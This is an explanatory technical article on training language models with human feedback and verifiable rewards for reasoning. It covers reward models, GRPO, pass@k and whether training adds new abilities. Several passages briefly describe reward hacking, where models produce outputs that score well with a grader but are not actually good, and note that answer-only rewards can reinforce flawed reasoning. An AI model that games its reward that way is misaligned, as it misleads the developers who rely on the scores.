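# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and verifiable rewards for multi-step reasoning: what improves and where the gains stop

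## Human feedback, verifiable rewards and how reasoning is scored

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a grader scores it, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, get these scores from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a second model trained on their choices scores new ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches the answer key or a program passes its tests.

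Human feedback and verifiable rewards suit different tasks. It is less clear whether they differ in how much they improve multi-step reasoning, or whether either enables a model to do anything it couldn't do before.

### The model before reinforcement learning

Training a language model begins with pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to improve the predictions. The result is a base model. Researchers also use "base model" for the model a reinforcement learning study starts from, which in programming experiments has often had training beyond pretraining.

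A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question well. Supervised fine-tuning closes part of the gap. People or stronger models write example responses, and further training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. In a variant called rejection fine-tuning, the model generates many responses itself, the developer discards those that fail a check, and the model learns to imitate the rest.

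Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a model writes out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate reasoning steps, before its answer. They put eight worked examples in the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM then achieved the best accuracy known at the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and beat a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task. The prompt changed no parameters, so PaLM must already have had the ability. Most of the reinforcement learning discussed below acts on chains of thought like these.

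### RLHF step by step

The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, who used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses written by contractors. About 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking gives pairs that match a preferred response with a less preferred one, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36.

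Next comes the reward model, a language model altered so that it reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry formula ties that number to the human choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

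Reward models trained on human preferences are noisy graders. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed on which of two responses was better about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with 69.6%. This is roughly as accurate as another contractor would be, but still wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs.

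In the last step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the language model toward higher scores. The literature calls the model in training the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

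The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. KL divergence is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and grows as the policy shifts toward text the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already used such a penalty in experiments where people picked the best of four responses.

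The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to the responses people compared. With enough optimization, the policy produces responses that score well but that nobody would prefer, which is called reward hacking.

### Replacing the reward model with a check

RLVR keeps the objective and swaps the grader. The reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

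Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write the RLHF and RLVR objectives side by side. The two differ mainly in where the reward comes from. RLHF needs no reference answers and can cover any request that the reward model can grade, such as writing a poem. RLVR requires a task whose result a program, called the verifier, can check. For a mathematics problem, the verifier extracts the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with the key. For code, it runs a suite of tests. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, also lists formal proofs, tool use and agent environments (settings where a model takes actions) as current sources of checkable rewards.

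The KL penalty is optional in practice, and some RLVR runs set $\beta$ to zero.

An outcome reward checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right number earns 1, while a sound solution with a slip in its last line earns 0. A process reward scores each step instead, but the judge is usually another learned model with the weaknesses of a reward model. Human labels do not fully solve this problem, since Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *DeepSeekMath* that about 20% of the annotations are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully prepared dataset of step-by-step judgments.

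### From a score to an update: GRPO

A raw score of 1 does not tell the algorithm how hard to push. Success on an easy problem is routine, while success on a hard one is informative, so the algorithm needs a baseline. PPO gets its baseline from an additional model that predicts the expected reward, and that model is typically about as large as the policy itself. Shao and colleagues dropped it. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

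$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$. Training makes the tokens of that attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how much any single update can gain by changing those probabilities.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct attempt gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If three of the four attempts are correct, each correct one gets $+0.58$ and the wrong one gets $-1.73$.

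For any 0-or-1 reward, if a share $p$ of the group is correct, a correct attempt has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so one success in 16 has an advantage of $+3.87$. Training therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, but if every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are all equal and every advantage is zero. With an outcome reward, every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so training also reinforces wrong turns in a solution that ends up correct.

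GRPO is an algorithm, while RLVR refers to a kind of reward. They are easy to confuse because they often appear together. Both GRPO and PPO can use rewards from either answer checks or a reward model, so a study that compares GRPO using answer checks with PPO using a reward model changes both the algorithm and the reward.

### Pass@1, pass@k and coverage

The usual measure of reasoning is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k a standard measure by using it to test Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

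Making exactly $k$ attempts and looking for a success gives an erratic estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number $n$ of attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. With four attempts, one of them correct, and $k = 2$, three of the six possible pairs contain no success, so the estimate is 50%. The formula is unbiased if the attempts are independent draws from the model, an assumption that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states along with the need for $n$ to be reasonably large relative to $k$. Plugging the observed success rate into $1-(1-\hat p)^k$ instead gives an estimate that is too low on average. In this example it gives $1 - 0.75^2 \approx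 44\%$.

Pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A solves half the problems in a test on 50% of attempts and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem on 10% of attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 48% | 41% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% |
| 10 | 50% | 65% |
| 100 | 50% | nearly 100% |

Model A is the better choice for someone who wants one good answer, while model B is better for someone who can easily check answers and make seven or more attempts. B has twice A's coverage, which is the share of problems a model solves at least once in a large, stated number of attempts.

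If B is a base model and A is the same model after reinforcement learning, training has more than doubled pass@1, but the model can no longer solve half the problems it once could. Researchers call training "sharpening" when it makes solutions the base model already produces more likely without adding new ones. They still dispute how much of RLVR's gain is sharpening and what pass@k can prove about it.

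Pass@k assumes an oracle that recognises the correct attempt, which a user often lacks. Majority voting, where the most common answer wins, needs no oracle and usually gives a lower figure. Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the attempts are. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a comparison at one fixed temperature can bias the result. In mathematics, a large $k$ also makes it more likely that a lucky guess will produce the correct answer. For this reason, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), who extended the measure from code to mathematics in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read a subset of the chains of thought by hand.

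### The recurring benchmarks

Three tests turn up in study after study.

- **MATH-500** is a set of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- **AIME** is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad with 15 problems, each with a number as its answer.
- **GPQA** tests expert knowledge of biology, physics and chemistry with graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and most studies use its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond.

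Scores from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, give a sense of how hard these benchmarks are. Yin and colleagues measured it at 71.6% on MATH-500, 43.4% on GPQA Diamond (where guessing among four options gives 25%) and 7.7% on AIME. The AIME figure averages three years of exams. A single year's two exams have only 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points. Careful studies average many attempts per problem; Yin and colleagues used 32.

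Good results on any of these after training on similar problems are weak evidence of transfer, which is a gain on tasks outside the training set. A loss on such tasks is called forgetting.

### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

RLHF did not begin as a method for reasoning. Open-ended text generation was the largest category of prompts used for InstructGPT, at 46%, and the main result of Ouyang and colleagues was that contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training lowered performance on some public benchmarks, including DROP, a reading test that requires discrete reasoning. Mixing in further pretraining updates reversed much of the decline.

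DeepSeekMath, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in February 2024, applied GRPO to mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. Its grader falls between human feedback and verifiable rewards because it was a learned reward model whose training labels came from checking answers rather than from human preferences. Shao and colleagues also found that training raised majority-vote accuracy but did not change pass@k, an early hint of sharpening.

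In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one sample per problem, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought but did not describe the reward. The two models may also differ in other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

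Two months later, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, an open recipe for training Meta's Llama 3.1 models with a last stage that rewarded only verified answers. They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts covering GSM8K, MATH and instructions with checkable constraints, and used a reward of 10 where others use 1. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 points on MATH and nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5%.

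*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported a much larger effect. It applied GRPO to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, without any supervised fine-tuning. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. Training lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. The resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% pass@1 on AIME 2024, and to 86.7% with majority voting. (The figure of 71.0% in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) and elsewhere comes from an earlier version of the R1 paper.) Responses grew steadily longer during training, and the model began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, though no one had given it examples of doing so.

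R1-Zero shows that training a strong base model with only a check on the answer can produce a very large gain. It doesn't show whether a reward model would have done worse, and a rise in pass@1 alone can't establish whether the model gained new abilities or became more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale runs.

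R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the released model, R1, was trained in a longer process that brought back preference feedback. This process alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and its last stage combined answer checks for reasoning with reward models for general requests. DeepSeek-V3, rather than human raters, judged the 66,000 response pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek-AI used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

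Yin and colleagues point out that mixtures like this are now common in production. These mixtures make it hard to attribute a released model's reasoning to either kind of reward.

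## What theory says reward-based training can and cannot do

RLHF and RLVR both maximize average reward minus a KL penalty. This objective has an exact solution, which describes the model that perfect optimization would produce. Some of the ways real training departs from this ideal make a model lose solutions it once had, while another may let it solve problems that the ideal model could not solve.

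### The ideal end point

Take one prompt $x$, with the base model as the reference. Multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see that no policy does better, solve this formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and substitute it into the objective. The reference model cancels:

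$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. The result is much older than language models. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces versions of it in control theory back to 2005 and 2007.

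The derivation holds regardless of where $r$ comes from. If a reward model scores one response a point higher than another, ideal training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,026 at $\beta = 0.1$. The multiplier is the same when the one-point lead is a mistake, which is why reward hacking becomes more likely as $\beta$ shrinks.

With a 0-or-1 reward, every correct response gets the same multiplier and every wrong one gets none. A success rate of $p$ therefore becomes

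$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

| Base model's success rate | After ideal training at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 95.7% |
| 1 in 22,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02% |
| 0 | 0 |

This is pure sharpening, yet a solution that the base model finds once in a thousand attempts becomes nearly certain.

### Can training reach what the base model cannot?

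The last row of the table underlies the best-known theoretical case that RLVR cannot teach a model anything new. A model's support is the set of responses it gives a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, originally argued that the trained model's support always lies within the base model's. In their proof, a correct solution with probability zero never appears among the model's own training attempts, so it contributes nothing to the update. Its probability therefore stays zero after that update and, by the same argument, after every later one. This means that if both models have unlimited attempts, the trained model can never solve a problem that the base model cannot. *On the Limits of RLVR* states the conclusion strongly, describing RLVR as inherently restricted in "its ability to discover solutions outside the original distribution".

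The trouble is the premise. A language model computes its next-token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total. Exponentials are always positive, so every possible response has some probability, however small. Wu and colleagues themselves note that softmax models have full support. For such a model the theorem is true but empty, because every solution was in the support from the start. (Exact zeros can arise at the sampling stage, since a common setting called top-p discards the least likely tokens at each step.)

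Wu and colleagues also derived a bound for solutions that are merely unlikely. Suppose the base model gives a response a probability of at most $\tau$ and the current policy's KL divergence from the base model is at most $\delta$. Without added exploration, one update can raise the response's probability to at most $e^{1/\beta}(\tau + \sqrt{2\delta})$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bound exceeds 1 unless $\delta$ is below about one billionth, so it does not constrain any policy that has moved noticeably from the base model.

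Repeated failures do not show that a solution is out of a base model's reach. If a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 0.037% (the 95% upper limit), as Wu and colleagues calculate in an October 2026 revision of their paper. Ideal training at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise a success rate of 0.037% to 89%. Sharpening alone could therefore enable a trained model to reliably solve a problem that the base model had failed thousands of times.

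### When every attempt fails

The ideal formula leaves out how the policy finds a rare solution. GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every attempt fails. If $G$ attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For groups of 16 and a success rate of 0.1%, that is $0.999^{16} \approx 98.4\%$, so only about one group in 63 contains a success. The all-fail share is still 85% at a success rate of 1%, and falls to 19% at 10%.

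When a model has a 1-in-100-million chance of sampling a solution, even the small gain in the table is impractical to achieve. DeepSeek's whole R1-Zero run sampled about 5.3 million attempts. Even if all of them had been at this one problem, probably none would have succeeded.

GRPO gives rare successes a large advantage, but not enough to offset how seldom they occur. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the expected correctness signal shrinks in proportion to $p$ as success becomes rare. Very easy problems also give no signal, because a group of 16 successes has no contrast. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 80% of groups contain both outcomes only when the success rate is between about 18% and 82%. Those figures fit groups of eight. With 16 attempts, the range widens to roughly 10% to 90%.

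*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found a correlation of −0.86 between relative performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. This fits the theory, but a weaker model would fail more problems anyway, so the correlation can't show that a lack of training signal caused the weaker performance.

Several methods try to recover the lost signal. DAPO, as described in *EP-GRPO* (2026), replaces groups that have no contrast with new ones. This saves computation but does little for a problem the model almost never solves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the opening part of a reference solution and lets it finish, which raises the chance of a success. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* gives guidance after a group has failed, and shows that guided attempts are more likely to produce a success than the same number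 of extra unguided ones exactly when the guided success rate is higher. The last two methods use information beyond the answer check, so their gains do not show what a model can learn from the check alone.

The zero-signal calculation holds for real training with few qualifications, but it covers only one problem at a time. A group of 16 failed attempts at a hard problem provides no training signal by itself. However, the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so successes on easier problems in the same batch can still make it more likely to solve the hard one.

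### Why coverage can fall

Ideal training multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. The revised version of *The Invisible Leash* proves that expected pass@k cannot fall at any $k$ under such training, because the success rate on each problem can only rise.

The original version had argued the reverse, that training lowers the entropy (the spread) of the responses and with it pass@k at large $k$. But entropy can also rise. The revision gives the example of a model that gives the wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10%. Multiplying the odds of the right answer by nine makes the two equally likely and raises entropy from 0.33 to 0.69. If a trained model's true coverage is lower than the base model's, the cause must be something the ideal formula leaves out.

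One possible explanation for the loss of variety is the absence of a KL penalty. When developers set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to zero, only the average reward counts, so a policy that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that uses a thousand. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to concentrate on a few solutions to the average-reward objective itself, which the KL term only counteracts.

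Keeping a small penalty may not be enough to preserve variety, because a real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. Suppose the choice is between a broad policy that is right 95% of the time, with a KL divergence of 2, and a narrow one that is right 99% of the time, with a divergence of 10. At $\beta = 0.1$ the broad policy scores $0.95 - 0.2 = 0.75$ and the narrow one $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$. Below $\beta = 0.005$ the narrow policy scores higher, because its small gain in accuracy outweighs its larger penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument in general form, but its prediction is qualitative and does not specify how small $\beta$ must be for a given language model.

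### Strategies that survive training

These arguments explain why a model might lose solutions, but not which ones. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific account in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. In their model, a policy first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then uses it to produce an answer. Training shifts both choices, and the policy's behavior on similar problems shifts together.

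Their Theorem 4.1 predicts what happens on a problem $x'$ that was not in training. For each training problem $x_i$, an overlap $c(x', x_i)$ measures how closely the model's internal features of the two problems align. Each strategy gets a total, the sum of the overlaps with all training problems on which that strategy is valid. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of strategies with the highest total, and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of strategies that work on $x'$. If training runs to convergence and $\beta$ then shrinks toward zero, the policy drops every strategy outside $\mathcal{S}$ and keeps the base model's proportions among the rest. The chance of choosing a valid strategy becomes

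$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(\mathcal{M} \mid x') = \frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{M} \mid x')}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \mid x')},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base policy.

Suppose that, on a new problem, the base model lists cases 50% of the time, uses algebra 30% of the time and uses symmetry 20% of the time. The training problems favored algebra and symmetry equally, so after training the model uses algebra 60% of the time, symmetry 40%, and never lists cases. If only symmetry works on the new problem, the model's chance of choosing a valid strategy rises from 20% to 40%. If only listing cases works, the chance falls from 50% to zero. The same training therefore produces transfer on one problem and forgetting on another, and we cannot predict which will occur from better results on the training problems.

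Under the corresponding theorem for supervised fine-tuning, only strategies that appear in the example solutions count toward the totals. Reinforcement learning supports every strategy that is valid on the training problems, including ones no teacher demonstrated. Cheng and colleagues offer this as a reason fine-tuning on examples tends to cause more forgetting.

Theorem 5.1 applies the same idea to coverage. It assumes that a response succeeds whenever its strategy is valid, and it has two halves that hold for any share of problems $\alpha$ and any number of attempts $N$ above $\log(4/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 20\%$ and $N = 1{,}024$ they read as follows:

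- **Coverage shrinks** by more than 10 percentage points if training removes every valid strategy on at least 20% of problems, and the base model's success rate is 0.29% or lower on no more than 5% of them.
- **Coverage grows** by more than 5 points if the base model's success rate is 0.024% or lower on at least 20% of problems, and the trained model's is 0.29% or lower on no more than 5%.

The problems that matter at 1,024 attempts are those a model solves about once in a thousand tries, which barely affect pass@1. Coverage can grow without any new strategies, because training can make a valid but very rare one common enough to appear within 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues saw coverage both grow and shrink in their sampling tests.

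Real training breaks several of the assumptions. The theorems treat the trained model's features as frozen, but training usually changes them. They also require the features of different training problems to be linearly independent. Real runs stop long before convergence, and for these the theoretical model predicts milder shifts in the strategy odds, with each training problem contributing in proportion to its overlap. Theorem 5.1 assumes an ideal answer stage, which leaves out errors in carrying out a sound plan. Because the strategy library is fixed, the theoretical model can't be used to test whether reinforcement learning ever creates a strategy. It shows only that transfer and wider coverage do not require a new strategy.

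Cheng and colleagues also use the model to study how accuracy changes with training compute. Assuming one training problem and an answer stage that has stopped improving, they prove that an S-shaped curve and a straight line, both plotted against the logarithm of compute, each approximate accuracy over a limited stretch of training. A good fit over such a stretch is therefore weak evidence about whether accuracy will later plateau.

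### New abilities from better steps

The strongest theoretical argument that reward-based training can produce new abilities is that it can make a model more reliable at steps it can already do, without teaching it new strategies. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, every step must be right, and errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right half the time solves the whole problem with probability $0.5^{10} \approx 0.1\%$. At 90% per step, the probability rises to $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. GRPO would learn slowly from the ten-step problem itself, since 98% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success. The signal would be close to its strongest on single steps, where half of all attempts succeed.

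Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call the decline in success with problem length a multiplicative barrier. They say a model lacks a capability if it can't produce a solution despite exhaustive sampling. They treat a success rate below about 2.3% as practically zero, because that is the upper limit on the rate after 128 failures. In their example, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step it succeeds 17% of the time, which they count as a new capability.

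Whether that change counts as a new capability depends on how many attempts the tester allows. At a success rate of 0.24%, 1,000 attempts would find a solution 91% of the time, so a tester who allowed that many would call the same change sharpening. The choice matters less for longer chains. On a 30-step problem, an improvement from 50% to 90% per step raises the success rate from about one in a billion to 4%. Nobody could sample the base model enough times to find a solution, so for practical purposes the trained model can do something new.

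The ideal formula doesn't account for this kind of gain because it adjusts each prompt separately. If a 30-step problem never appears in training, it earns no reward, and the formula leaves its success rate unchanged. The gain comes from shared parameters, since practice on single steps changes how the model carries out those steps in other problems. Wang and colleagues' experiments with invented algebraic systems support the link between accuracy on steps and accuracy on whole problems. The experiments also suggest a drawback, which the researchers call capability erosion. Because training maximizes the average reward, it can lower accuracy on some problems in exchange for larger gains on others.

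The assumption most likely to fail is that the steps are independent. One misunderstanding can spoil several steps, and a model that rechecks its work can recover from an error. The product of the per-step success rates can be too high or too low.

### When correct steps pay off

In practice the reward often covers only the full problem, so the model must work out from final answers which steps were right. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, ask when this works. Their model already has a set of basic operations, which they call tasks, and must learn which one to use at each step. For task $j$ at step $s$, the task-advantage ratio is

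$$\rho_{s,j} = \frac{P(\text{answer passes} \mid \text{task } j \text{ chosen at step } s)}{P(\text{answer passes} \mid \text{another task chosen at step } s)}.$$

On average, an update makes a task more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below. Suppose that, for every policy that picks the right tasks at least as often as the base model, the right task has a ratio of at least $1 + \alpha$ at every step and every wrong task stays below 1. (This margin $\alpha$ is unrelated to Cheng and colleagues' share of problems.) Training then finds the correct sequence with high probability. The number of updates in the proof grows roughly with the square of the number of steps and with $1 + 1/\alpha$. It also grows as the base model's chance of picking the right task falls.

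The condition is easy to meet when partly correct work helps. If each wrong step halves the chance of a correct answer, and the choices at different steps are independent, the right task has a ratio of at least 2 however long the chain is. Parity problems, at the opposite extreme, require the model to find which of $d$ input bits determine the answer, and any wrong selection still gives the correct answer half the time. Including the right bit helps only if every other choice is also right, so the margin is $1/2^{d-1}$, or about one in 520,000 for 20 bits. Barzilai and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in ordinary reasoning, where a wrong step usually lowers the chance of success.

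Their failure case is much simpler. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the model writes two digits. The verifier accepts "1, 1" after either prompt and "2, 2" after prompt 1. Always writing 1 therefore passes every time, while always writing 2 passes half the time. Let $p_0$ be the base model's chance of writing 1 at each step. A response that starts with 1 passes with probability $p_0$. A response that starts with 2 passes with probability $(1-p_0)/2$, because the prompt must be 1 and the next digit must be 2. The ratio for writing 1 is the first probability divided by the second, or $2p_0/(1-p_0)$, which is above 1 only when $p_0$ is more than a third.

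A base model with $p_0 = 0.3$ starts just below the threshold. Training raises its average accuracy from 33.5% to 50% but lowers its success rate on prompt 2 from 9% to zero, even though the perfect solution was not especially rare at the start.

Unlike real RLVR, Barzilai and colleagues use no KL penalty, fix the number of steps and do not let the tasks improve. They also resample until they have a success and train only on successes, which assumes away the zero-signal problem. Learning from failures as well would not by itself remove the trap. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives more weight to the rare successes on prompt 2, but with very large groups this only lowers the threshold from a third to a quarter. More importantly, their model chooses its tasks by position alone, regardless of the prompt. A language model can read the prompt and learn to write "2, 2" after one prompt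 and "1, 1" after the other.

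## Early experiments with human judgments of reasoning

Training only on final answers gives a model no direct signal about which of its steps were right. People can provide that signal by judging the steps, and in 2022 and 2023 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI measured how much this helps. Other experiments from the same period tested what happens when training optimizes heavily for human approval.

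### Right answers and right steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K and measured two error rates. Answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Step error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions human annotators judged to contain a wrong step.

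One version of the model started from a prompt with five worked examples and then learned only from the answer check. Another learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. The team also trained two reward models. The outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, which can be checked without human judgment. The process reward model learned from annotators who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. At test time, each system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

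| Training | Method of choosing | Answer error | Step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer check only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
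| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Using the answer check produced almost as many right answers as using full human solutions, but more of those answers were reached through wrong steps. The step figures are rough because annotators examined only 200 solutions per system and often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both annotators marked it, and 22.8% if one annotator was enough. The differences among the last three rows are too small to be meaningful.

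Choosing among 96 solutions also obscures how reinforcement learning changed the solver itself. When the imitation model wrote a single solution, always taking the most likely next token, it got 41.1% of answers wrong. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 35.0% with the answer check, 34.4% with the process reward model and 31.2% with the outcome reward model. Human step judgments were therefore about as useful as the answer check, and the lowest error rate came from the outcome reward model, a learned grader that had no step labels.

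Uesato and colleagues suggest that this odd result arose because the outcome reward model had learned to recognize bad steps, so it gave low scores to right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Its predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers caution that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

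The process reward model may have had too little data. The reinforcement learning was also basic by current standards. In each of five rounds, the model imitated its own best-graded attempts without learning from the bad ones. R1-Zero has since shown that checking answers can achieve far more with a stronger base model and a much larger training run.

### A grader trained on 800,000 step labels

OpenAI tried the same idea with about 80 times as many step labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had annotators label each step of 75,000 solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. Shao and colleagues later noted many wrong labels in the resulting dataset, PRM800K. Lightman's team mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, because labels on convincing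 mistakes are the most informative. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

Lightman and colleagues used reward models to select solutions, not to train the solver by reinforcement learning. A fixed model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose the one it scored highest. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct, so ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%. With this method the system solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions.

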